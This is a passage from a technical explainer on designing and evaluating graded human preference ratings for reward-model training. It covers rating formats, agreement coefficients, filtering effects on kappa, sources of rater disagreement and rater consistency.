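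Averaging also brought back ties, as 22% of the comparisons had a rounded score of 0. With three raters, no zero on the scale and a maximum span of two points, this could happen only if all three answered "slightly better" but split two to one over which response they favoured. The project therefore identified near-ties through these split judgements, and left them out of reward-model training.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements, or 18%. That is a fairly high share, given that the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences. The rate also varied with the model that wrote the responses, which a forced choice would have hidden. Under the standard instructions for using memory, participants chose "about the same" for 21.1% of pairs from GPT-5.2, but only 9.8% of pairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

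"About the same" doesn't distinguish two good responses from two useless ones. NVIDIA's option "neither response is valid" separates out the worst cases. The guidelines give the example of a user who asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time, so picking a winner would be pointless. HelpSteer3-Preference excludes every comparison in which at least one rater chose this option.

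### Verbal labels and sliders

Words such as "better" and "much better" are quick to use, but people interpret them differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found a similar difference between the two vendors that supplied raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scores for the general, scientific and coding comparisons, which Scale AI handled, had two peaks, one near "better" for each response. Scores for the multilingual comparisons, which Translated handled, had a single peak near zero.

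The developers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that users had shared, so the responses differed less. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the scores have one peak near zero, and the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT but produced two peaks. Raters may penalise faulty code more heavily than clumsy writing, or Scale AI may have changed its training between projects. Anyone who pools the two sets of answers has to decide whether "much better" meant the same thing in both.

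A slider from 0 to 100 replaces verbal labels with numbers, but the rater still needs to know what the ends mean. If 50 means no preference and 100 means certainty that A is better, the slider records confidence. If 100 means that everyone would choose A, it records the rater's estimate of the share of people who would. If 100 means the largest difference the rater can imagine, it records the size of the difference, but that maximum may vary greatly between raters.

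*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested a slider for comparing two robot movements. In simulations and two user studies, the robot learned people's preferences more effectively from slider positions than from plain choices. This supports collecting a degree of preference, but doesn't show that a slider is better than three or four labelled answers.

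*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) provides more direct evidence. In this study, 40 crowdworkers in each of four conditions judged the output of dialogue systems. Their ratings of individual responses were more consistent on continuous scales than on a scale with a few fixed points.

Sliders also have practical drawbacks. *Sliders for the Smart* (Funke, Reips and Thomas, 2011) found that web survey respondents took longer and gave up more often with sliders than with ordinary buttons, and that the problems were greater among those with less education. The study's software is dated, and paid raters are less likely to give up, but the extra time still matters to a project that buys tens of thousands of comparisons.

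### Comparing two responses or rating each one

Raters can instead score each response separately, and the developer can subtract one score from the other to get a degree of preference. This requires fewer judgments when there are many responses, because nine responses need nine ratings but form 36 pairs. Separate ratings can also show that both responses are bad. On the seven-point accuracy scale that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, any summary that mentioned something absent from the post could score at most 5, however poor the alternative was.

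Subtracting one response's rating from the other's can misstate the rater's preference when the rating scale is coarse. Suppose a rater's exact opinions of two responses are 2.6 and 3.4. Both round to 3, and the difference disappears. If the opinions are 3.4 and 3.6, they round to 3 and 4, so a much smaller difference produces a larger recorded preference. A similar problem occurs at the top of the scale, where two excellent responses both get the highest score even if one is clearly better.

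HelpSteer2-Preference is well suited to measuring this loss because raters both scored the responses and stated a preference between them. The correlation between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Of the comparisons with a strong preference, 93.4% had helpfulness scores three or four points apart. Yet raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Conversely, 7.4% of pairs had different scores but no overall preference, probably because raters' opposing answers cancelled out.

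Ratings and comparisons therefore agree closely about large differences, but comparisons separate many pairs that ratings score as equal. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues connect this with older survey research in which people ranked or rated their values. They cite McCarty and Shrum (2000), who found that people gave more differentiated answers when made to choose than when asked for ratings. Since most current models give passable answers to most prompts, the pairs that ratings score as equal may be the ones a developer most needs to separate.

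The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how interchangeable the formats are. The same people scored the responses just before comparing them, and a rater who has just scored two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to report preferring the one scored 2. The developers had also averaged several raters' answers and removed outliers, which reduces the noise that would lower the correlation.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harm. In one task, the students rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the preferred one was a little better or much better. Every student did both tasks on the same items, at different times and in a different order.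 Under the instructions, the students decided for themselves what "quality" meant.

Neither format produced clearly better agreement between students. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for graded preferences. When Dsouza and Kovatchev considered only which response was judged better, the figures were 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. They conclude that no evidence supports the common belief that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous.

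The two formats also led to different labels. A student's verdict (A, B or no preference) was the same in both formats in 60% of cases. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the student favoured one response in the comparison and rated the other higher. The correlation between stated degrees of preference and rating differences was 0.55. Only about a quarter of the items on which students disagreed sharply in one format also drew sharp disagreement in the other.

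Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing, but inconsistent raters would produce much the same figures. The students never repeated either task in the same format, so there is no way to tell how much of the 12% reflects the change of format and how much would have appeared without it. Removing the most contentious items raised the correlation only from 0.55 to 0.59, which could support the researchers' inference, but even moderate rater noise on ordinary items would also explain so small a rise.

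A project that wants to train on differences between responses is safer asking raters for the difference directly than calculating it from separate ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got comparatively weak reward models in early experiments when they converted ratings into differences. They collected both kinds of judgment, which costs more but also shows whether the preferred response was good in its own right.

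### Best-worst scaling and magnitude estimation

Two older methods measure degree of preference without asking raters to interpret "slightly" or "much". In best-worst scaling, a rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the items are A, B, C and D, and the rater picks A as best and D as worst, those two answers settle five of the six pairs: A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C is unknown.

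Each item appears in several sets, and its score is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ number of appearances

If raters see an item eight times and choose it as best five times and as worst once, its score is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. The degree of preference comes from how often the item wins or loses, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so both methods give the same score to an item that always wins by a little and one that always wins by a lot.

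In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative words and short phrases were, using both best-worst scaling and ordinary ratings. They randomly split each method's answers in half and checked how similar the rankings from the two halves were. With the same total number of answers, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable rankings.

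Santhanam and Shaikh, however, found best-worst scaling less consistent than ratings on a continuous scale when raters judged dialogue systems. The difference in material may explain the conflict. A rater can take in four words at a glance, but four chatbot responses may run to a thousand words, which are hard to keep in mind while looking for the worst response. The responses in a set also have to answer the same prompt. Each score is therefore relative to the other responses in the set, and a 0.5 on one prompt can't be compared with a 0.5 on another.

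Magnitude estimation comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, and S. S. Stevens did much to develop it. The rater gives a reference item a number, say 10, and gives every other item a number in proportion. If the items are lights, one that looks twice as bright as the reference gets 20 and one that looks half as bright gets 5. The scale has no upper limit and no fixed number of steps. Because one person may use numbers up to 30 and another up to 5,000, researchers usually take logarithms and standardize each person's answers before combining them.

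For preferences, the reference would be a pair of responses. A rater who calls the difference in that pair 10 would call a difference three times as large 30. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to state, described in the previous section, work similarly but use money as the unit. If people could follow the instruction, the numbers would meet the requirements of an interval scale and also support statements about ratios.

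In linguistics, Bard, Robertson and Sorace (1996), in *Magnitude Estimation of Linguistic Acceptability*, introduced magnitude estimation for judging how acceptable sentences sound, hoping for finer distinctions than fixed scales allow. Weskott and Fanselow (2011), in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, compared it with a seven-point scale and yes-or-no judgments. They found that it was no more informative than either and tended to produce more irrelevant variation.

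Part of the difficulty may be specific to sentences, because nobody knows what zero acceptability would be, and "twice as acceptable" means little without a zero. A difference between two responses does have a natural zero, a tie, so magnitude estimation might suit preferences better than acceptability. But raters would have to keep a reference pair in mind while reading new and unrelated text, and the result for sentences gives little reason to expect that letting raters choose their own numbers would yield more information.

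### Strength inferred from response time

Instead of asking raters how strongly they prefer a response, a project can try to infer this from how long they take to choose. This relies on the idea, introduced in the previous section, that strong preferences lead to quick choices. But raters may also choose quickly because they read fast, the text is short or they are bored.

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues developed, deals with this by comparing times only within groups where such factors are roughly constant, for instance among one rater's answers. It has four steps:

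1. Divide the comparisons into groups, for example by rater or by length of text.
2. Within each group, sort the comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Add an artificial entry with a reward difference of 0 at the bottom of each list.
4. Adjust the reward model so that its reward differences (the winner's score minus the loser's) put the comparisons in the same order.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the top entry has to win against everything below it, then the second entry against the rest, and so on. For two comparisons with reward differences d₁ and d₂, where the rater was quicker on the first, the probability of the observed order is

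P = e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is the artificial entry, since e⁰ is 1. Suppose a rater took 1.2 seconds over the first comparison and 2.3 seconds over the second. If the reward model gives them differences of 1.7 and 0.5, P is 0.67 × 0.62, or 0.42. If it gives them 0.5 and 1.7, P is 0.20 × 0.85, or 0.17. Training maximizes P, so it pushes the reward model to give the quicker choice the larger difference. The artificial entry keeps both differences positive, because a comparison with a negative difference would rank below that entry, which is meant to be at the bottom. When a group has one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

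Only the order of the response times matters. Times of 12 and 230 seconds would have the same effect as 1.2 and 2.3, so a long delay because a rater took a break has a limited effect. The same procedure works with any other sign of strength of preference, including a stated degree or the level of agreement between raters.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the true difference for every pair. They simulated choices and response times, partly with the drift-diffusion model, and gave each simulated group its own random speed. ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data and recovered the relative sizes of the differences better. When the researchers shuffled the response times, the results got notably worse, so much of the gain came from the times. A rival method that converted each time directly into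 a reward difference did worse than ignoring the times, because it treated a group's slowness as a sign of weak preferences.

These simulations test whether ResponseRank can use the signal if it exists. They can't show that it exists in people's response times, since the researchers built it into the simulations.

ResponseRank performed poorly when it used the real response times recorded in MultiPref, even though the researchers had grouped the comparisons by rater and text length and ranked only two at a time to limit the effect of noise. Agreement between raters was the most useful signal. With it, ResponseRank reached the Bradley-Terry model's final score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer comparisons.

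The times recorded in MultiPref also covered other tasks, so a project that measured only the time from showing two short responses to the rater's click might find a clearer signal of preference strength. If the responses took minutes to read and check, raters would still spend most of the measured time reading.

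## Agreement between raters

Developers often check graded preferences by having several raters judge the same comparison. If the raters independently give the same answers, the instructions are probably clear and the raters attentive. Two raters can disagree about which response is better, or only about how much better it is. The usual agreement coefficients combine both kinds of disagreement in one number.

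### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same answer. A project can require the full answers to match, so that "better" and "much better" count as a disagreement, or only require the raters to prefer the same response. Neither version corrects for chance agreement, even though two raters who toss coins will prefer the same response half the time.

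Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of answers but gave them in random order. The score is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. It counts all disagreements equally, so two raters who call the same response "slightly better" and "better" disagree as much as two who call opposite responses "much better".

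Quadratic-weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − O / E

O is the average squared difference between the two raters' answers to the same comparison. E is the same average taken over every pairing of one rater's answers with the other's, including answers to different comparisons. Answers of 1 and 3 contribute a squared difference of 4, and answers of −3 and 3 contribute 36.

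Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same comparison, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two answers in the dataset, whoever gave them. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. For ordered answers, it avoids the assumption of equal steps by measuring distance in ranks:

disagreement between answers c and k = (n_c / 2 + n_between + n_k / 2)²

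In this formula, n_c and n_k are how many times each of the two answers occurs in the dataset, and n_between is the number of answers that lie between them.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports kappa rather than alpha because its roughly 1,000 raters rarely worked on the same items. This is a weak reason, since alpha doesn't need the same people to rate every item.

### A worked example

Suppose three raters compare ten pairs of responses on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The sign shows which response they prefer, and the size of the number shows how strongly.

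| Rater | Answers to comparisons 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, −1, −1, −2, −2, −3 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3 |
| C | −1, −1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 1, −2, −2, −3 |

Rater B always prefers the same response as A, but always rates it "much better". Rater C gives the same ratings as A except on the four comparisons that A found close, where C prefers the other response.

Between A and B, four answers differ by 2 points, four by 1 and two by 0, so O is (4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 10, or 2.0. Each rater's answers average zero, so E is the sum of the two raters' average squared answers, which are 3.8 for A and 9 for B. Kappa is 1 − 2.0 / 12.8, or 0.84. Between A and C, four answers differ by 2 points and the rest match, so O is 1.6. C's average squared answer is also 3.8, so E is 7.6 and kappa is 1 − 1.6 / 7.6, or 0.79.

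B and C have similar coefficients but very different faults. If A is right, B's hard labels would all be correct, but B's answers contain no information about strength of preference. C's strengths match A's exactly, but four of C's ten hard labels would be wrong.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Same direction | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Kappa for direction only | 1.00 | 0.20 |
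| Average gap in strength, ignoring direction | 1.2 points | 0 points |
| Weighted kappa, −1 and 1 two steps apart | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Weighted kappa, −1 and 1 one step apart | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Alpha for ordered answers | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The last two rows reverse the order because raters cannot answer 0. If the calculation numbers the six possible answers from 1 to 6, −1 and 1 become neighbours, and a change of winner counts no more than a change from "slightly better" to "better". Because alpha avoids assuming that the steps are equal, it also gives no extra weight to a change of winner. Between A and C, the disagreement for answers of −1 and 1 is (4/2 + 0 + 4/2)², or 16, the same as for answers of 1 and 2.

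A project can avoid this problem by reporting agreement on direction and agreement on strength separately. In the table, the direction kappa and the average gap in strength are enough to identify what is wrong with each rater.

### How filtering raised agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 on raters' original answers, which they call moderate agreement. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest answers to each comparison and dropped comparisons where those answers spanned more than two points. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped comparisons with an average of zero. They conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

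Selecting similar answers automatically raises kappa, because kappa measures how similar the answers are. Suppose three raters choose among the six answers at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 pass the two-point rule, and weighted kappa among those 60 is 0.83. Six of them mix answers of −1 and 1 and average close to zero, and without them kappa is 0.86. Random answers filtered this way would therefore come close to the published figures. If the calculation treats −1 and 1 as neighbours, as the software that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite does by default, the two values fall to 0.76 and 0.77.

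The real raters were clearly not answering at random. Their kappa before filtering was 0.489, and the filter removed about 10% of comparisons, whereas it would have removed 72% if all three raters had answered at random. Both facts are better evidence of the raters' quality than the kappa of 0.878 after filtering.

What the filter removes depends on how many people judged the comparison:

- With three raters, it drops every comparison on which they disagree about the winner, unless all three answered "slightly better".
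- With four raters, it drops only comparisons that split two against two, and keeps some of those if at least three of the answers were "slightly better".
- With five raters, it never drops a comparison. At least three of the five must prefer the same response, and three answers on one side cannot span more than two points.

Five answers of −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3 therefore pass the filter. The project keeps 2, 3 and 3, averages them to 2.67 and rounds to 3. Two raters strongly preferred the other response, but the stored label is "much better" and the three remaining answers look almost unanimous.

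After the last step, all three answers in each remaining set favor the same response, so the kappa of 0.878 doesn't show how often raters agree on which response is better. It can still vary with how closely they agree on the strength of the preference.

The filter can still be reasonable for training, since a comparison with widely spread answers may contain a mistake and the developers wanted to avoid pairs whose preference they could not estimate confidently. But the coefficient calculated after filtering is a poor basis for judging the raters or the instructions. For the separate helpfulness ratings, *HelpSteer2* reports that agreement rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review every rating. That rise may reflect corrected mistakes, but reviewers can also teach raters to share their taste.

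Wang, Zeng and colleagues applied the same filter to HelpSteer3-Preference and report a kappa of 0.890. Kappa was lowest for the multilingual comparisons, at 0.857, compared with 0.894 to 0.897 for the other three groups. The multilingual raters may not have disagreed more than the others. They gave milder answers, which makes E smaller, so the same amount of disagreement lowers kappa more. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives an average squared disagreement of about 0.9 for both the multilingual and the general comparisons.

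### Direction and strength in recent studies

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference predict agreement on which response is better. The test hides one rater's answer, keeps the comparison if the remaining raters all prefer the same response, and checks whether the hidden rater preferred it too. The hidden rater agreed in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the remaining answers had an average strength of 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases where the average was higher.

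The perfect score follows from the filter. If two of the three published answers are 2 and 2, 1 and 3, or any stronger pair, the third cannot be negative without the spread exceeding two points. The third can favour the other response only when both answers are "slightly better". The paper limits its conclusion to cases where the remaining raters agree, but even there the contrast between weak and strong answers mostly reflects which comparisons NVIDIA published, so a fair test needs the answers from before filtering.

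Dsouza and Kovatchev published unfiltered agreement figures for their computer science students. Pairs of students gave the same verdict on 59% of comparisons, counting "no preference" as a verdict. In another 22%, exactly one student had no preference, and in the remaining 19%, the two preferred different responses.

Weighted kappa rose slightly, from 0.40 for direction alone to 0.43 with strength included, which suggests that the stated strengths carried some information. If the students had assigned "a little better" and "much better" at random, including strength would have lowered kappa to roughly 0.36. The students may have agreed on which differences were large, or they may only have agreed on the winner more often when they felt strongly. The combined kappa cannot distinguish these explanations, but a table showing how often raters agree on the winner at each combination of strengths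 would, and it requires no additional ratings.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72 after they removed the 13% of comparisons on which students differed by three or four points. They take this as evidence that the remaining data are of high quality, but much of the rise is automatic here too. Under the same rule, kappa for two students who answered at random with the same mix of answers would have risen from 0 to about 0.47, though they would have lost 22% of their comparisons.

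### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements in the raters' original MultiPref and HelpSteer2 answers to taste or interpretation rather than mistakes, which weakens the case for removing them. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, where weighted kappa was 0.268, and 24% of HelpSteer2, where it was 0.389.

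The HelpSteer2 figure comes from differences between separate ratings, and subtracting one noisy rating from another adds their errors. That may partly explain why the figure is lower than the 0.489 for direct preferences, but the two scales also differ.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each, and their agreement on the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

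| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
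| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust server that performs well. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request. Disagreements about safety appear only in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts that Anthropic collected to provoke harmful answers.

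More than 75% of the disagreements involved style, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers are usually wrong to treat disagreement as noise. The samples are small, and the researchers inferred the causes without asking the raters why they disagreed. Errors also played a part in almost a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases, where one rater may have noticed a false claim that another missed.

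Raters can disagree even when they have the same tastes and nobody makes a mistake. People change their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated the task favored the same response again in only 58.6% of "slightly better" cases and 73.9% of "much better" ones. Raters may also see the same difference between two responses but have different thresholds for calling it "much better". A single round of answers is not enough to tell these causes apart.

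### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and compared the probabilities each assigned to the response it scored higher. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes assigned that response an average probability of 0.786 when raters agreed, 0.798 when the pair was contested, and 0.820 when raters significantly preferred opposite responses. On HelpSteer2, the averages were 0.751, 0.722 and 0.731, in that order.

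If raters split evenly, the population preference is about 0.5, and the reward model's prediction should be close to that. Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority vote made the MultiPref model less decisive, but by about the same amount whether or not raters agreed. Its average predicted preference was 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for contested ones.

The researchers also tested whether a small reward difference could signal that raters disagree. Their measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the chance that a contested pair has a smaller reward difference than an agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The single-score models they tested got between 0.400 and 0.494 on MultiPref and between 0.481 and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

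Their alternative predicts a normal distribution for each response's reward, with a mean and a spread. During training, a difference between the two rewards counts as a tie if it is between −0.5 and 0.5, a slight preference if it is from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if it is larger. The model learns to match the proportions in which raters gave each answer. If half of them strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B, the model can fit this split with equal means and a wide spread, which a single score per response cannot represent.

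This raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, without making the model less accurate at picking the response raters preferred. A second model, which predicts how many raters will give each helpfulness score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was about two percentage points less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model. Even at 0.648, the model ranks a pair that raters agreed on as more contested than a pair they disagreed on about 35% of the time. These models can help select pairs for extra raters but are too unreliable to replace those raters.

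Language models used as judges had a similar problem. With one common judging prompt, they picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models only on prompts where people agree, so that a model doesn't lose points for a defensible choice such as asking what an ambiguous request means. But such a test doesn't measure how a model handles questions on which its users differ.

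### The reliability of an average

The average of many ratings can be very reliable even when individual raters often disagree. If 60% of a large population prefer A and 40% prefer B, two people drawn at random will choose the same response only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Yet in a poll of 1,000 people, the share preferring A would almost always fall between 57% and 63%, and a second poll would give nearly the same result.

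The Spearman-Brown formula describes how reliability grows with the number of raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two single raters across many comparisons, and R is the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of k raters. If we treat the original kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference, 0.489, as a correlation, averages of three raters would have a reliability of 0.74 and averages of five 0.83. A project can therefore get a fairly dependable average without discarding any answers. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

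Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, report the reliability of an average in a study of where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot responses. They placed the same advertisement at one of four positions in a response, from before the first sentence to after the last. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, with ties allowed, for 258 conversations. The advertisement had a "sponsored" label in one of the two conditions.

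To measure split-half reliability, the researchers randomly divided the conversations in half. They fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model to each half to score the four positions, then correlated the two sets of scores. Because each half contained only half the data, they applied the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2. They repeated this procedure for 100 random splits. For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

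These figures show that the ranking of the four positions hardly depends on which conversations the researchers used. They don't show whether individual raters agreed, because each comparison had only one recorded judgement per question. The scores imply fairly mild preferences. With the label, the last position scored 0.364 and the first 0.176, so the last would win about 67% of comparisons between the two, ignoring ties and the effect of presentation order.

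Individual answers were also hard to predict. The most accurate model Ai and colleagues tested, which they had trained on their own data, correctly predicted 50.5% of answers with the label and 55.8% without it, across all six questions. Raters had three options, so guessing would get about a third right.

The split was by conversation, so answers from the same twelve people could appear in both halves. If those twelve shared an unusual dislike of advertisements at the start, both halves would show it. Splitting the raters into two groups would test whether other people would give the same ranking, although six people per group is very few.

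Averaging also complicates claims that an AI judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, compares AI judges with the average of two experts' ratings and warns against drawing that conclusion from the results. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.49. An equally reliable third rater would also correlate at 0.49 with each of them, but at 0.57 with their average, because averaging cancels out some of their individual errors. An AI judge that correlated at 0.57 with the average would therefore be no better than one more human rater.

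## Consistency of a single rater

A rater who compares the same two responses on different days may pick a different winner. These changes account for part of the disagreement between raters, and a project can measure them only by asking the same person the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that every answer reflects a preference, note that such repeats are rare in the most widely used datasets.

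### Repeating, rewording and swapping

The simplest test repeats an item unchanged after some time:

test-retest consistency = repeated items with the same answer ÷ all repeated items

Few people choose exactly the same number when they repeat a rating on a scale from 0 to 100, so Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as the same if they are within a set distance, such as 15 points. With a graded scale, a project team has to decide whether "better" followed by "much better" counts as a match.

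Other tests check whether a rater's preference stays the same when an item is reworded without changing its meaning, or when the two responses swap positions. Tests can also check whether a rater judges different items involving the same value, such as privacy, in a similar way.

| Test | What a low score suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same item, later | The rater has no settled preference, or finds the responses very close | Fixed habits, such as always picking the response on the right |
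| Same meaning, new wording | The answer depends on particular words | Whether the rater would have changed the answer anyway |
| Same responses, positions swapped | The rater favours a position or reads only part of the text | Other biases, such as a liking for length |
| Different items, same value | The rater has no coherent position on that value | Good reasons for treating the items differently |

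A low score on the first test doesn't prove that a preference is missing. If a rater picks A with probability p each time and has forgotten the first answer, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a rater compares the same two responses twice, each time independently choosing the first with probability p. The two choices agree 90.5% of the time when p is 0.95, 62.5% when p is 0.75, 52% when p is 0.6 and 50% when the rater chooses at random. With one repeat per item, a slight preference therefore looks almost the same as no preference.

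A high consistency score doesn't prove that the project measured what it was meant to. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Each could repeat their own answers perfectly, even though the two are judging different things.

### A retest after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their first answers. They favoured the same response in 51 of them (68.0%). As noted in the previous section, the rate was lower for comparisons first rated "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6%) than for those first rated "much better" (34 of 46, or 73.9%).

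The gap is in the expected direction but within sampling error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points, and an interval that accounted for the 75 answers coming from only ten people would probably be wider. If four more of the slight preferences had held, the gap would have almost vanished.

The researchers counted a repeat as consistent only if the participant favoured the same response both times. Twelve slight preferences and twelve strong ones failed this test. The published figures combine changes to "about the same" with changes of winner, so anywhere from 0 to 41% of slight preferences and from 0 to 26% of strong ones could have reversed.

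Counting ties as failures penalises slight preferences more, because a tie is only one step away on the scale. Suppose a rater calls any perceived difference smaller than 0.5 a tie, and perceives differences with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If the true difference is 1, the rater calls a tie 24% of the time and favours the worse response 7% of the time, for a total failure rate of 31%. If the true difference is 2, the total failure rate is 7%. Ties and reversals also affect training differently, because a reversal gives the opposite hard label, while a tie only indicates that the responses are close.

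None of the 75 original answers was a tie, although ties made up 18% of the study's main judgements. This is very unlikely to be chance, so the researchers probably repeated only comparisons with a stated preference. Strong preferences also made up 61% of the repeated comparisons but 43% of all stated preferences in the dataset. Reweighting the two rates to match the dataset lowers the overall figure from 68% to about 65%.

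The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, and describe its accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the raters' consistency of 73.9%. However, a model's accuracy can exceed the raters' consistency. If a rater favors one response in each pair and picks it 85% of the time, two answers to the same pair match about 74% of the time, and a model that always predicts the favored response is right 85% of the time. The best possible accuracy is as low as 74% only if the rater always gives the same answer for about half the pairs and chooses at random for the rest. Leaving ties aside, the best possible accuracy could be anywhere between 74% and 85%.

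### Stable ratings of similarity

Raters were much more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, every rater saw three of the pairs twice, with the two responses swapped the second time and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated ratings of each kind, 16 matched the first rating for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none changed by more than one point.

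The same raters agreed much less with one another than with themselves. On overall similarity, two raters differed by at least two points in 21.9% of cases, so the average squared difference between raters was at least 0.88, compared with 0.33 between a rater's own two answers. Changes within individuals can therefore explain less than half of the disagreement. The rest seems to reflect lasting differences in how people judge similarity, although this estimate rests on only 24 repeats.

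Similarity is also easier to judge consistently than preference. A similarity rating doesn't pick a winner, so a small change of mind cannot reverse it, and swapping the two responses should not affect it. Raters repeated their ratings within one session, so they may have remembered their first ones. A one-step change counted as a minor deviation in this study, but in the memory study even a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure.

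### Position effects

People can prefer one of several identical things because of its position. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. Two chatbot responses usually differ in some way, so position should influence raters less.

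Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5% when all strengths are counted, the same lean described earlier for slight preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the response people read last may have made a stronger impression. The second responses may also have been better. Raters' separate helpfulness scores favoured the second response in 39.3% of comparisons and the first in 33.9%, but these scores don't settle the question, because the same people gave them just before comparing the responses and had presumably read the responses in the same order.

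A project can estimate the effect by showing each pair in both orders and adding a constant to the Bradley-Terry model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b)))

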